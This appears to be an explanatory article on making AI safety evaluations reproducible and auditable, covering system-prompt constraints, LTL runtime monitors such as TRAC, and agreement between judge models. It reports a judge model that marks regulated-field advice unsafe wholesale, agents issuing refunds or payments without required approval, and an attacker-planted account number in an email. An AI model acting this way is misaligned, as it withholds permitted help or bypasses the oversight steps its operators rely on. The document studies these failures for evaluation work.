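# Reproducible and Auditable Safety Evaluation of AI Systems Against Stated Constraints

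## From a written constraint to a verdict

Evaluators test an AI system's safety by running it on chosen inputs and judging what it does. They often judge it against a *declared constraint*, which is a rule on the system's behaviour, or a condition on its release, written down before the evaluation starts. For example, a company caps the refunds its chatbot may issue, or a developer publishes a list of requests its model should refuse. The evaluation ends in a *verdict* that the system satisfied the constraint, that it violated it, or that the evidence does not settle the matter. Evaluators and auditors want to know whether someone else who follows the same steps would reach the same verdict, and whether an outsider can check how the first evaluator reached it.

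### Sources of declared constraints

Many constraints sit in a *system prompt*, the natural-language instructions that a developer places ahead of anything a user types. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of system prompts, describes them as the main way developers turn a general-purpose model into a particular product, and notes that users rarely see them. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the text of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and found that about 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety policy. Among lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER or MUST NOT, 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content. These proportions are rough because most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, and the sorting program put only 35 of 48 sampled passages in the right category. Still,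 a good share of what developers declare probably consists of instructions like "call this tool before that one", which a program can often check.

An agent usually runs under instructions from several parties. The model's provider sets baseline rules, the company that deploys the model adds its own, and users may add preferences at the lowest priority. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) point out in *Prompt Governance?* that these parties do not fully see one another's constraints. An outside evaluator may see even less. Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts Anthropic publishes for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was tool and protocol material. If the leaks are accurate, an evaluator who relies on the published prompt tests against only a fraction of the rules in force.

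Some developers also publish a specification for the behaviour of all their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The current version, which OpenAI presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026, groups its guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Safety frameworks instead tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards the company requires as those risks rise.

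Governments write constraints too. A July 2025 US executive order restricts federal agencies to language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for providers of the most advanced models to supply a written specification, including the system prompt, and for evaluators to receive it.

### Why a written rule is not evidence of behaviour

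All these texts record what somebody wants a system to do. A language model processes an instruction as more text, and its output depends on its training, the rest of the conversation and, in part, chance. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about what system-level instructions achieve. Some papers report that explicit statements of values reduce unsafe output. Others report that models lose track of rules in long contexts, break constraints despite explicit directives, or follow lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

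Developers are fairly open about the gap. In March 2026, OpenAI gave four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind revisions of the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, no training covers every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for reasons that fail in new settings. In October, after the new version came out, OpenAI again admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

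System prompts still affect what a model does. In 2025 an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused it to make false claims of a "white genocide". Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) discuss the incident in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*. They grant that prompts are worth disclosing, because a regulator who reads them learns what the developer intends, and a version history shows who changed what and when. But they worry that a provider with well-drafted instructions could pass such a review even if its model does not follow them. The regulator would then have certified the developer's intent instead of the model's performance. According to *Prompt Governance?*, US procurement policy comes close to this. Vendors may offer the system prompt as evidence of neutrality, and the guidance does not clearly require anyone to test what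 the prompt does.

So somebody has to run the system and look.

### An agent with four constraints

Suppose an online shop deploys a customer-service agent, a language model that answers messages and can issue refunds through the shop's payment system. Under its system prompt, the agent must reply in at most 200 words, get a person's approval before refunding more than $500, give no legal advice, and be courteous. To test whether the agent follows a constraint, an evaluator needs an *operational criterion*, the exact test that stands in for the constraint during the evaluation. The table gives one possible criterion for each constraint, though another evaluator could reasonably choose others.

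| Constraint | Possible operational criterion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | No reply contains more than 200 strings of characters separated by spaces | Full text of every reply |
| Refund rule | Every refund above $500 has an earlier approval by a named employee | Payment log with amounts and times; approval log |
| Ban on legal advice | A reviewer with a written guide finds no reply that applies the law to the customer's own case | Whole conversation |
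| Courtesy rule | A reviewer answers "yes" when asked whether a reasonable customer would find the reply polite | Whole conversation |

A program can apply the criteria for length and refunds. This is a *mechanical check*, a procedure specified so fully that it leaves no judgement to whoever runs it. The legal-advice and courtesy criteria need *judgement-based evaluation*, in which a person or a *judge model* decides. A judge model is a language model prompted to give verdicts on another system's behaviour.

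### From constraint to published claim

An evaluation goes from the constraint to an operational criterion, then to test inputs, a run of the system, a record, a verdict and a published claim. Two careful teams can differ at every step.

Writing the criterion already changes the rule a little. "At most 200 words" leaves open whether an order number is a word, whether the signature counts, and whether the limit covers each message or the whole exchange. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) took this step for two human-resources applications. A language model drafted yes/no questions from each application's system prompt, and subject experts checked them. The final set included questions such as whether the word count was at most 200 and whether the tone was constructive. Shergadwala left out conditional rules of the form "if X, do Y". When Y is missing from an output, a judge who sees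 only that output cannot tell whether X was false or the application ignored the rule. The refund rule is conditional in this way. A transcript that doesn't mention approval could come from a $300 refund that needed none or a $600 refund that skipped it, so the table requires the payment and approval logs.

The choice of test inputs limits which violations an evaluation can find. If every simulated customer asks for less than $500, the agent may never face the refund rule, however many conversations the evaluator runs. Evaluators can also distort a result after testing by dropping confusing items or rewording prompts that went badly. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, a 2026 essay from the organisation TAIRC, recommends freezing the inputs and the scoring instructions as a versioned package before testing. Others can then verify that the package is unchanged by checking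 its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the package.

Two evaluations of "the same model" can be run under quite different conditions. The essay describes two teams that ask one model the same question. One team calls a dated version through a programming interface, saves the full system prompt and runs every item five times. The other picks the model in a consumer app, pastes in a prompt and copies the first response. The app may add instructions that the evaluator cannot inspect. For the shop's agent, an evaluator would also have to specify which tools it may call and which documents it can look up. Replies vary even when all of this is fixed. Shergadwala cites measurements by Atil and colleagues in which the accuracy of language models varied by up to 15% across identical runs, at settings meant to remove randomness.

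The *record* is the stored inputs, outputs and actions of one run. If it is incomplete, a violation can go unnoticed. Suppose the test software resends a message whenever the agent's reply is malformed, and stores only the last attempt. The evaluation then measures the agent together with a retry mechanism, which may not be what the shop deploys. If a discarded attempt triggered a refund, that refund will be missing from the record.

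Verdicts are harder to reach on replies that no one foresaw. If the agent writes that a customer "may have further rights under consumer law", the evaluator has to decide whether that is legal advice. Interpreting the rule is difficult in itself, and an evaluator who does so only after seeing the reply can lean towards a preferred result without noticing.

The next step is to state the claim, which tends to leave out the conditions of the test. For example, "In 400 simulated conversations with the May version, the agent made no refund above $500 without a logged approval" becomes "the agent obeys its refund policy" in a sales brochure. The TAIRC essay describes a system that correctly summarises 92 of 100 selected public documents. That result might justify further research, or a limited pilot in which staff check every summary against its source, but it does not justify replacing the staff.

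### Repeatability, reproducibility, validity and auditability

*Repeatability* means that the same evaluator, using the same materials, gets the same result. *Reproducibility* means that a different evaluator, working from the documentation, also gets that result. *Validity* is how closely the verdict tracks what the constraint is about. *Auditability* means that the evaluation leaves enough evidence for an outsider to check how the evaluator reached the verdict.

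Measurement science and computing have used "repeatability" and "reproducibility" differently, which can confuse readers of older papers. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which issues the international vocabulary of measurement, defines repeatability using the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location over a short time. For reproducibility, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM advises people to state what changed and what did not. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) quotes a chemistry textbook's example, in which a student who does five titrations in quick succession measures repeatability, while different staff who do them in different laboratories measure reproducibility. The textbook calculates the reproducibility variance by adding the variance within a laboratory to the variance between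 laboratories.

Computing developed its own definitions. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, among the first to take up the problem for computational work, used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data, and he thought a clerk could judge whether that had been done. ACM, the computing society, at first used "reproducibility" for work by an independent team with its own materials. It then swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A result now counts as reproduced when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and as replicated when that team develops its own. From here on, both terms stay close to ACM's newer definitions, and "replication" means a test that someone builds from scratch.

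Whether an evaluation gives the same result also depends on which part someone repeats. A script that counts words by splitting text at spaces returns the same counts whenever the evaluator runs it on the stored replies, even though the agent would write different replies if asked again. A second evaluator who knows only that the limit is 200 words might count hyphenated compounds as two words and include the signature, so a reply that the script counted as 198 words comes to 203 and exceeds the limit. The original verdict is therefore repeatable, but it is not reproducible until its author publishes the script.

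A summary figure can be reproducible even when many of the verdicts behind it are not repeatable. This can't happen with a single verdict, because the textbook formula for the spread across evaluators includes the spread within one, so a verdict that varies for one evaluator will also vary across several. For example, reviewers who reread a borderline reply may change their minds about whether it is courteous, while two firms that each rate thousands of replies both find that about 4% are discourteous.

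Verdicts can be reproducible and auditable without being valid. Suppose a reply counts as courteous if it contains "please" or "thank you". Every evaluator will reach the same verdict every time, but a rude reply such as "Thank you for finally reading the instructions" will pass. An experienced service manager's ratings may be more valid but less reproducible and auditable. They match what customers feel quite closely on average, but she wavers on close calls and could not write down her rule for someone else to apply.

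Auditability is separate from reliability. The shop might check its refund rule with a sound program, get the right answer each time and have a contractor confirm it, but then delete the payment logs and publish only the words "no violations". The result is correct, but an outsider can't check it. In another case, two reviewers might disagree on half of the legal-advice cases but keep every conversation, their guide and their reasons. Their verdicts shouldn't be given much weight, but an auditor could find the replies they disagreed on and see how each reviewer interpreted "legal advice".

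## Mechanical checks

A mechanical check is a function f that maps the record r of one run to a verdict f(r), which is "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". The same record always gets the same verdict. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write the function as f: (I × O)⁺ → V, where I is the set of possible inputs to the AI system, O is the set of its possible outputs, (I × O)⁺ is the set of all non-empty sequences of input-output pairs, and V is the set of verdicts. Because f depends only on inputs and outputs, an auditor who has only the logs can compute it.

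Most real checks depend on more than the record. The shop's refund check, for example, needs a list of employees who may approve refunds. If the shop removes a former employee from the list, the check may count that person's approvals from last month as violations, even though the logs have not changed. To repeat a verdict, an evaluator therefore has to freeze the record, the reference data, the checking code and the libraries it calls, since a library update can change things like how a program splits text into words. The check must also avoid hidden inputs such as today's date or a live web lookup. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) use a program that draws no random numbers, breaks ties by stock ticker, and counts fees in whole units so that a rounding error cannot flip a verdict. They also run it twice on the same input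 and confirm that the results match byte for byte.

### From word counts to sequences of actions

The simplest checks test the text of a reply for its length, a required keyword or a format. IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, has about 540 instructions with 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), has 58 types, each with its own checking function. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many constraints real users set have no easily verifiable ground truth, and that their own can seem contrived as a result. Text checks also can't verify an agent's actions. If the shop's agent writes "I have refunded your $600", a text check can confirm that the sentence is there but not that any money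 moved.

An evaluator can check what an agent did by comparing the database at the end of the run with the state that the rules permit. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by a language model, and calls tools that read or change a shop's or an airline's database. Each task has only one permitted outcome, so nobody has to judge the conversations, which can reach that outcome in many ways. In one task, the agent passes only if the return of a water bottle is the sole change to the database and the agent's messages contain two dollar amounts that the customer wanted to know. To make the outcomes unique, the team ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguity.

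An agent can still break a rule on the way to the right final state. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a final-state comparison can miss. It ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and checked the process as well as the outcome. In one banking example, two agents file the same dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank also requires written confirmation. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right final state, but only 116 of those also followed the required process. Fixed rules about the order of events and the use of tools caught 137 of the other 466. Only a judge model caught the remaining 329, which failed requirements that depend on the meaning of what the agent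 said.

These proportions depend on the set-up. The test software submitted a request only after the customer had confirmed it, so the fixed rules had less to catch. The judge model agreed with an expert on 88% of the 120 runs the team used to develop it, so some of the 329 are probably false alarms.

A program can check rules over single actions by looking at each tool call alone. The shop might forbid refunds above $2,000, for example, or calls to tools outside an approved list. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that such rules cannot handle. In two banking runs, an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, and in the other it pays an account number that an attacker planted in an email. The payment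 call has the same form in both runs, so a checker can tell them apart only by looking at the earlier steps.

Rules over sequences of actions make that possible because they can require one event to come before another. Agents often break such rules even when they get the right answer. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models multi-step procedures to carry out with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. The wrong order may do no harm in an arithmetic exercise, but an agent that issues a refund before it is approved has already cost the shop money.

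### Linear temporal logic

Sequence rules need a notation for time. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, adds a few time operators to ordinary logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models.

LTL treats a record as a series of numbered steps. At each step some basic statements, called *propositions*, are true and the rest are false. Formulas combine propositions with the usual connectives, ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("implies"), and with four operators:

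- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- G p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, read "p until q", means that q is true now or at some later step, and that p is true at every step before then.

For example, G(¬authenticated → ¬access) forbids access to data at any step where the agent is not authenticated.

For the shop's rule, let *refund* be true at a step where the agent pays out more than $500, and let *approval* be true at a step where a named employee approves that payment. "No large refund until approval" looks like ¬refund U approval. This is slightly wrong, because U requires the approval to come at some point. A customer who only asked about opening hours would leave behind a violating record. The formula has to allow for conversations without any large refund:

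φ = (¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund

Logicians call this pattern "weak until". A program can evaluate it by *progression*, which means going through the record one step at a time and replacing the formula with whatever still has to hold afterwards. To progress p U q, the program checks whether q is true now. If it is, the formula is satisfied. If not, p must be true now, and p U q must hold from the next step on. To progress G p, it checks that p is true now and keeps G p for the rest. Applying both rules to φ and collecting terms gives

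φ after one step = approval now ∨ (¬refund now ∧ φ)

The table applies this to two records. In both, a customer asks for a $600 refund, an employee approves it and the agent pays it, but in record B the agent pays before the employee approves.

| Step | Event | True proposition | What remains of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Customer asks for $600 | none | φ |
| A2 | Employee approves | approval | True |
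| A3 | Agent pays $600 | refund | True |
| B1 | Customer asks for $600 | none | φ |
| B2 | Agent pays $600 | refund | False |
| B3 | Employee approves | approval | False |

At A1 and B1 neither proposition is true, so the formula becomes False ∨ (True ∧ φ), which simplifies to φ. At A2 the approval makes the whole expression True, and the later payment cannot change that. At B2 there is a refund but no approval, so the formula becomes False ∨ (False ∧ φ), which is False. The approval at B3 cannot change the result, because False stays False under progression. A final-state comparison would pass both records, because each ends with a $600 refund and an approval on file.

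If the record stopped after the first step, φ would still be undecided. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied and currently violated. "Currently" means that a continuation of the record could still change the result. After A1, φ is currently satisfied, because no refund has gone out. The rule "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email", or G(refund → F email), is currently violated from the refund until the email. A program that watches a live agent cannot report a definite violation while the email may still come, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run has ended.

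The formula φ covers one refund. After the first approval, φ becomes True and stays True, so a second large refund in the same conversation would pass without its own approval. Unless the shop intends one approval to cover both, the checker needs a copy of φ for each refund. *AgentLTL* creates these copies automatically by collecting the relevant values from the record and substituting each one into the formula.

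### TRAC: a labeller and a monitor

The table depends on someone having marked the steps at which an approval or a large refund took place. A payment log records refunds directly, but an employee may approve one by typing "fine, go ahead" into a chat window. Alamdari and colleagues designed TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) for such records. A *labeller*, which can be an ordinary program or a language model, lists the propositions that are true at each step. A *monitor* then progresses the LTL formula and returns a verdict and the steps that changed the formula, so that a reader can find where the violation happened. In the version for auditing logs, the monitor restarts after each verdict and can count repeated violations.

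The team tested TRAC on logs from language-model agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and carrying out a school science task. The agents had instructions to follow rules such as delivering package 2 before package 1, or examining an item in the step after picking it up. TRAC used a language model as its labeller. Its competitors were three kinds of judge model:

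- one that received the log and the rules in plain English;
- one that also received examples of compliance and violation;
- one that received the examples plus a correct list of the true propositions at every step.

Alamdari and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its reported findings that are correct with the share of all true findings that it reports. Averaged over 40 runs, TRAC scored higher than the judges. Even with small labelling models, it beat the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judge models the list of correct propositions did not reliably help them, which suggests that they could recognise the individual events but had trouble reasoning about their order.

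The comparison favours TRAC in one respect. The correct answers came from TRAC's own monitor running on perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors, whereas a judge could also lose points by interpreting an English rule differently from the formula. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Further tests isolated reasoning about time. The researchers generated lists of unrelated observations, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", so that a model could not predict the next event from how invoices or deliveries usually go. They asked the model whether each list satisfied a constraint, and half of the lists did. The simple constraint required A to happen and B to happen later. The complex one branched into 16 alternative sequences.

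Alamdari and colleagues first varied the distance between the relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple constraint, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and fell almost to chance accuracy, while frontier models stayed accurate. On the complex constraint, frontier models declined too. The researchers then varied the number of constraints a model had to judge at once, from 1 to 20, and found much the same pattern. This test is harder to interpret for complex constraints because the distance between events also changed, from about 23 steps with one constraint to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. Adding entities to each step again lowered the accuracy of smaller models on the simple constraint and frontier models on the complex one. Neither more precise wording nor the LTL formula itself reliably helped. The researchers left TRAC out of these tests because its monitor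 makes no mistakes when the labels are right.

TRAC also ran alongside live agents. This version samples possible next steps and, when a violation looks likely, re-prompts the agent or replaces its output. For every model in every setting, at least one of these interventions reduced violations.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that when TRAC's monitor reports that the formula has been violated or satisfied, that verdict is correct however the record continues. The proof assumes that the labeller never makes a mistake, but language models labelled propositions with 98 to 99% accuracy in the science setting, 87 to 99% in the cooking setting, and only 77 to 79% in the truck setting.

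Labelling errors carry over into the verdict. If the labeller marks "I'll look into approving this" as an approval, the monitor will validly derive "satisfied" from a false premise. TRAC therefore still relies on judgement, but deciding whether one message is an approval is easier to do and to review than deciding whether a whole conversation complied. When a language model does the labelling, only the step from labelled record to verdict is a mechanical check.

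Kekatos and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with records published by other researchers. They wrote rules that required an approval before any risky action and applied them to 483 recorded attacks on agents. Three monitoring programs, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu, flagged the same 347 records. Reproducibility was excellent, but only 6 of the 483 records contained an explicit approval, so in practice the rules flagged almost any action that the labelling step had classed as risky. That step matched keywords in tool names and classed 47 of 54 tools correctly. In 1,980 runs from *τ-bench*, none of the 26 tools registers an approval, although in 52.5% of the runs the customer gives permission in words before the agent changes anything. An evaluator has to turn those words into a labelled event before applying a formula like φ to the logs.

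### Investment advice as an executable action

An evaluator doesn't need a labeller if the system's output is structured data. Barbieri and colleagues had AI advisers return stock tickers, dollar amounts and the identifiers of any facts they cited, then checked the result as if it were an order about to be placed. Each scenario specifies the client's holdings and cash, the permitted stocks, the maximum number of recommendations and the available facts. Eight exact tests check for errors such as overspending, buying a stock outside the permitted list or citing a fact that is not in the scenario.

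One test checks whether an adviser raises a client's fees by splitting an order. The broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 of an order, or part of $1,000, so a client with $900 pays $2.50 for a single order but $5.00 for two orders of $450. The check computes ⌈450/1000⌉ + ⌈450/1000⌉ = 2, where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to a whole number, compares it with ⌈900/1000⌉ = 1, and returns "fee-worsening split". It doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of the stocks. Another test rejects orders under $250, on which the fee would exceed 1%.

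Evaluations of investment advice often measure how closely it agrees with a reference portfolio. To test what this misses, Barbieri and colleagues built 120 scenarios and five artificial advisers, four of them with deliberate faults. They ran each adviser five times on each scenario, producing 3,000 outputs. One faulty adviser picked the reference stocks but split its orders. Its agreement score was 0.94, and it chose the same stocks every time, but only 58% of its runs passed all the tests. Because the researchers built it to fail in this way, the results show that an adviser can agree closely with the reference portfolio and still fail compliance tests, but not how often this happens in practice.

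They also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 harder scenarios, with three runs per scenario under each of three prompts. The table gives the share of runs that broke no rule, which the paper calls "validity".

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Rules stated in words | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fee arithmetic already worked out | 1.00 | 0.99 |

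The facts in these scenarios did not include the fee, so the low scores for the bare request are not surprising. But stating the rules hardly helped, while supplying the worked-out arithmetic removed nearly every violation. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation, not judgement. This fits GPT-5.5, whose violations under the bare request were all split or undersized orders. Opus 4.8 mostly failed differently, giving no dollar amounts in 30 of its 72 runs. It may have omitted them because it could not work out the fees, but the check shows only that they were missing.

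An early trial produced a different kind of false result. A limit of 500 tokens (word fragments) cut off one model's answers, and the program counted them as refusals to recommend anything. The check worked as designed, but the record it used was faulty. The team raised the limit and added a field to the record that marks truncated answers.

### What the guarantee covers

A mechanical check guarantees the verdict on one fixed record, but it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in its next run. In *τ-bench*, the database tools respond identically every time, but the agent and the simulated customer are both language models, so two runs of the same task can soon diverge. The shop's agent may pass the refund check on Monday's conversations and still pay out $600 without approval on Tuesday.

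The guarantee also covers only the rule that someone encoded. Barbieri and colleagues certify that an order respects the stated limits, not that it will make money, and they leave out taxes and price movements during the trade. Elkoussy and Perez note that a harmful procedure remains harmful even when an agent follows it perfectly.

Beaver, a verification framework for language models, offers a guarantee about outputs that the model has not yet produced. It also starts from a function that returns pass or fail on a text, but instead of applying it to one stored reply, Beaver calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's reply to a given prompt will pass. A lower bound of 0.92, for example, means that the reply has at least a 92% chance of passing. Beaver's main method works only for constraints where no later text can undo a violation. A 200-word limit qualifies, because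 a reply that has passed 200 words cannot become shorter, but a requirement to end with a greeting does not. The bounds hold only for the prompts in the test set and one way of sampling from the model, so they do not cover a customer's request that is worded differently.

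## Judgement-based evaluation and agreement between judges

A person or a judge model has to read the conversation to decide whether it complies with the shop's rules on courtesy and legal advice. Evaluators try to make these decisions repeatable by writing down how to reach them.

### From rubric to verdict

A *rubric* lists the criteria for a verdict and describes what meets or fails each one. For the ban on legal advice, the shop's rubric might fail any reply that applies a law to the customer's own case, and pass a reply that only explains the returns policy or suggests seeing a lawyer. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) uses a separate safety rubric for each test prompt. Reviewers rejected a rubric if it missed harmful behaviour that the prompt requested, drew no clear line between harmful and permitted content, contained contradictory or redundant criteria, or was too vague to apply to evidence.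 The three expert reviewers also labelled the responses and agreed unanimously on 97.88% of them before resolving the rest. They labelled from the definition of the safety category, without the rubrics, so their agreement does not show how well the rubrics work.

A judge model's prompt contains the rubric, the record and the required answer format. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models six yes/no questions about each response and requested a one-line explanation for every answer. One question was whether the response was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking as unsafe most responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Its explanation was that a language model should not give such advice at all.

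The choice of judge can change the result. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) treat the rubric, the judge and the settings as one measuring instrument, and do not compare scores from different instruments. Their judges graded conversations on a five-level severity scale, with GPT-5 as the reference. Of the failures that GPT-5 put in the two most severe levels, a judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44% as "low" or "pass". Two much larger judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way for 4%. These disagreements with a stronger model are not proven errors, but an evaluator who used the smallest judge would probably miss many serious failures.

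Evaluators often combine the verdicts of several judges. If two judges return a pass and one returns a fail, a majority vote gives a pass, while a rule that counts any single fail gives a violation. The stricter rule misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so the evaluator should choose between them before seeing any results. When judges score on a longer scale, a vote may produce no majority. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score news summaries from 1 to 5, and at least three of them gave the same score in only 974 of 1,280 cases.

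Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Three of Han and Kim's five judges were Claude models, and they agreed with one another more than three small judges from different companies did. The groups also differed in model size, so the shared developer may not be the cause.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

To find out how far a verdict depends on who gives it, an evaluator can have two judges assess the same records. Suppose they rate 100 of the agent's replies:

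| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 90 | 4 |
| Judge A fails | 4 | 2 |

The two judges both pass 90 of the 100 replies and both fail 2, so their raw agreement is 92%. Chance could account for most of this agreement, because each judge passes 94 replies. Two judges who passed replies at random at that rate would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of them and both fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so they would agree on 88.72%.

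*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges fill. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. Gwet assumed that judges agree by luck only on cases where they are uncertain. For two possible verdicts the estimate is pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes, here 0.94:

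pₑ = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.8072 / 0.8872 ≈ 0.91

When half the replies pass, both estimates of chance agreement are 0.5. As verdicts become more lopsided, Cohen's estimate rises towards 1 and Gwet's falls towards 0. If the judges had both passed 46 replies, both failed 46 and disagreed on the other 8, with each judge passing 4 of them, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84.

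Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this divergence. On one question in Shergadwala's study of workplace applications, repeated verdicts agreed 99.80% of the time. AC1 was 0.996, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings, was only 0.523. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as an artefact of lopsided verdicts and prefers AC1.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues are more sceptical of high agreement percentages. They translated responses into five languages and checked whether each judge kept its verdict. On advice in regulated fields, the safety verdicts of one judge, Command-A, matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but *Krippendorff's alpha* was only 0.09. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle several judges and missing scores. For the 100 replies above, it is also about 0.29. They conclude that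 in such cases the judge mostly repeats the most common label, so a high match rate is weak evidence that it is reliable. Another judge, GPT-4o mini, matched 100% of the time, but alpha was undefined because it gave every response the same verdict.

Which figure is more useful depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The two judges agreed on 92% of replies, and AC1 reflects that. An evaluator looking for violations cares about the 10 replies that at least one judge marked as failing, and the judges agreed on only 2 of those. Publishing the four counts lets readers see this and calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

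### The Stability Trap study

A judge can also repeat its verdict while changing its reasons. Shergadwala tested this in January 2026 with two simulated applications. One wrote performance reviews from feedback on employees, and the other wrote "career vision statements" from workers' histories and goals. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters) each wrote one text for each of 80 fictional workers, 320 in all.

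The same four models then each judged all 320 texts 90 times, for a total of 115,200 evaluations. Each application had one set of objective questions, such as whether the text kept to a word limit, and one set of subjective questions, such as whether it showed empathy. For every question, the judge had to give a justification and a yes or no answer. Shergadwala set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero.

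The verdicts hardly changed between runs. Average agreement ranged from 99.30% to 99.99%, depending on the application and the type of question. The lowest agreement was 88.6%, for the 8-billion-parameter judge on a question that combined several requirements. Subjective verdicts were slightly more consistent than objective ones.

Shergadwala computed the stability of the reasons in three steps:

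1. A program extracted the core of each justification. For a word limit this was the number of words the judge had counted, for a question about exact wording it was the quoted text, and for a question about tone it was the judge's statement without punctuation and filler words.
2. A language model turned each extract into a list of numbers, so that extracts with similar meanings had similar lists.
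3. A clustering algorithm grouped extracts that were nearly identical, with a threshold strict enough to separate "155" from "156".

The score is the size of the largest group divided by the number of runs. If a judge counted 185 words in 17 of 90 runs and gave no other number more often, the score would be 17/90, or about 19%. The table shows average scores for some of the questions.

| Question | Stability of reasons |
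|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Does the career statement keep to its word limit? | 30% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms? | 47% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the career statement mention at least two listed skills? | 92% |
| Does the review give at least two project examples? | 96% |

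Judges could count a few named items consistently, but not the words in a paragraph. The score also depends on the number of runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. For the 200-word limit, the score was 33% with five runs and 19% with all 90, partly because one justification out of five is already 20%.

Shergadwala did not test whether the verdicts were correct, so a judge could have been wrong 90 times in a row and still scored 100% for agreement. Under any fixed way of counting, a text has only one word count, so roughly 80% or more of the word counts the judges stated for the reviews must have been wrong. The yes-or-no verdicts could still be right, since a 150-word review passes whether the judge counts 140 words or 160. Shergadwala also did not vary the judge prompt systematically, and used short texts and models that are now old.

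### Do the reasons matter if the verdict stays the same?

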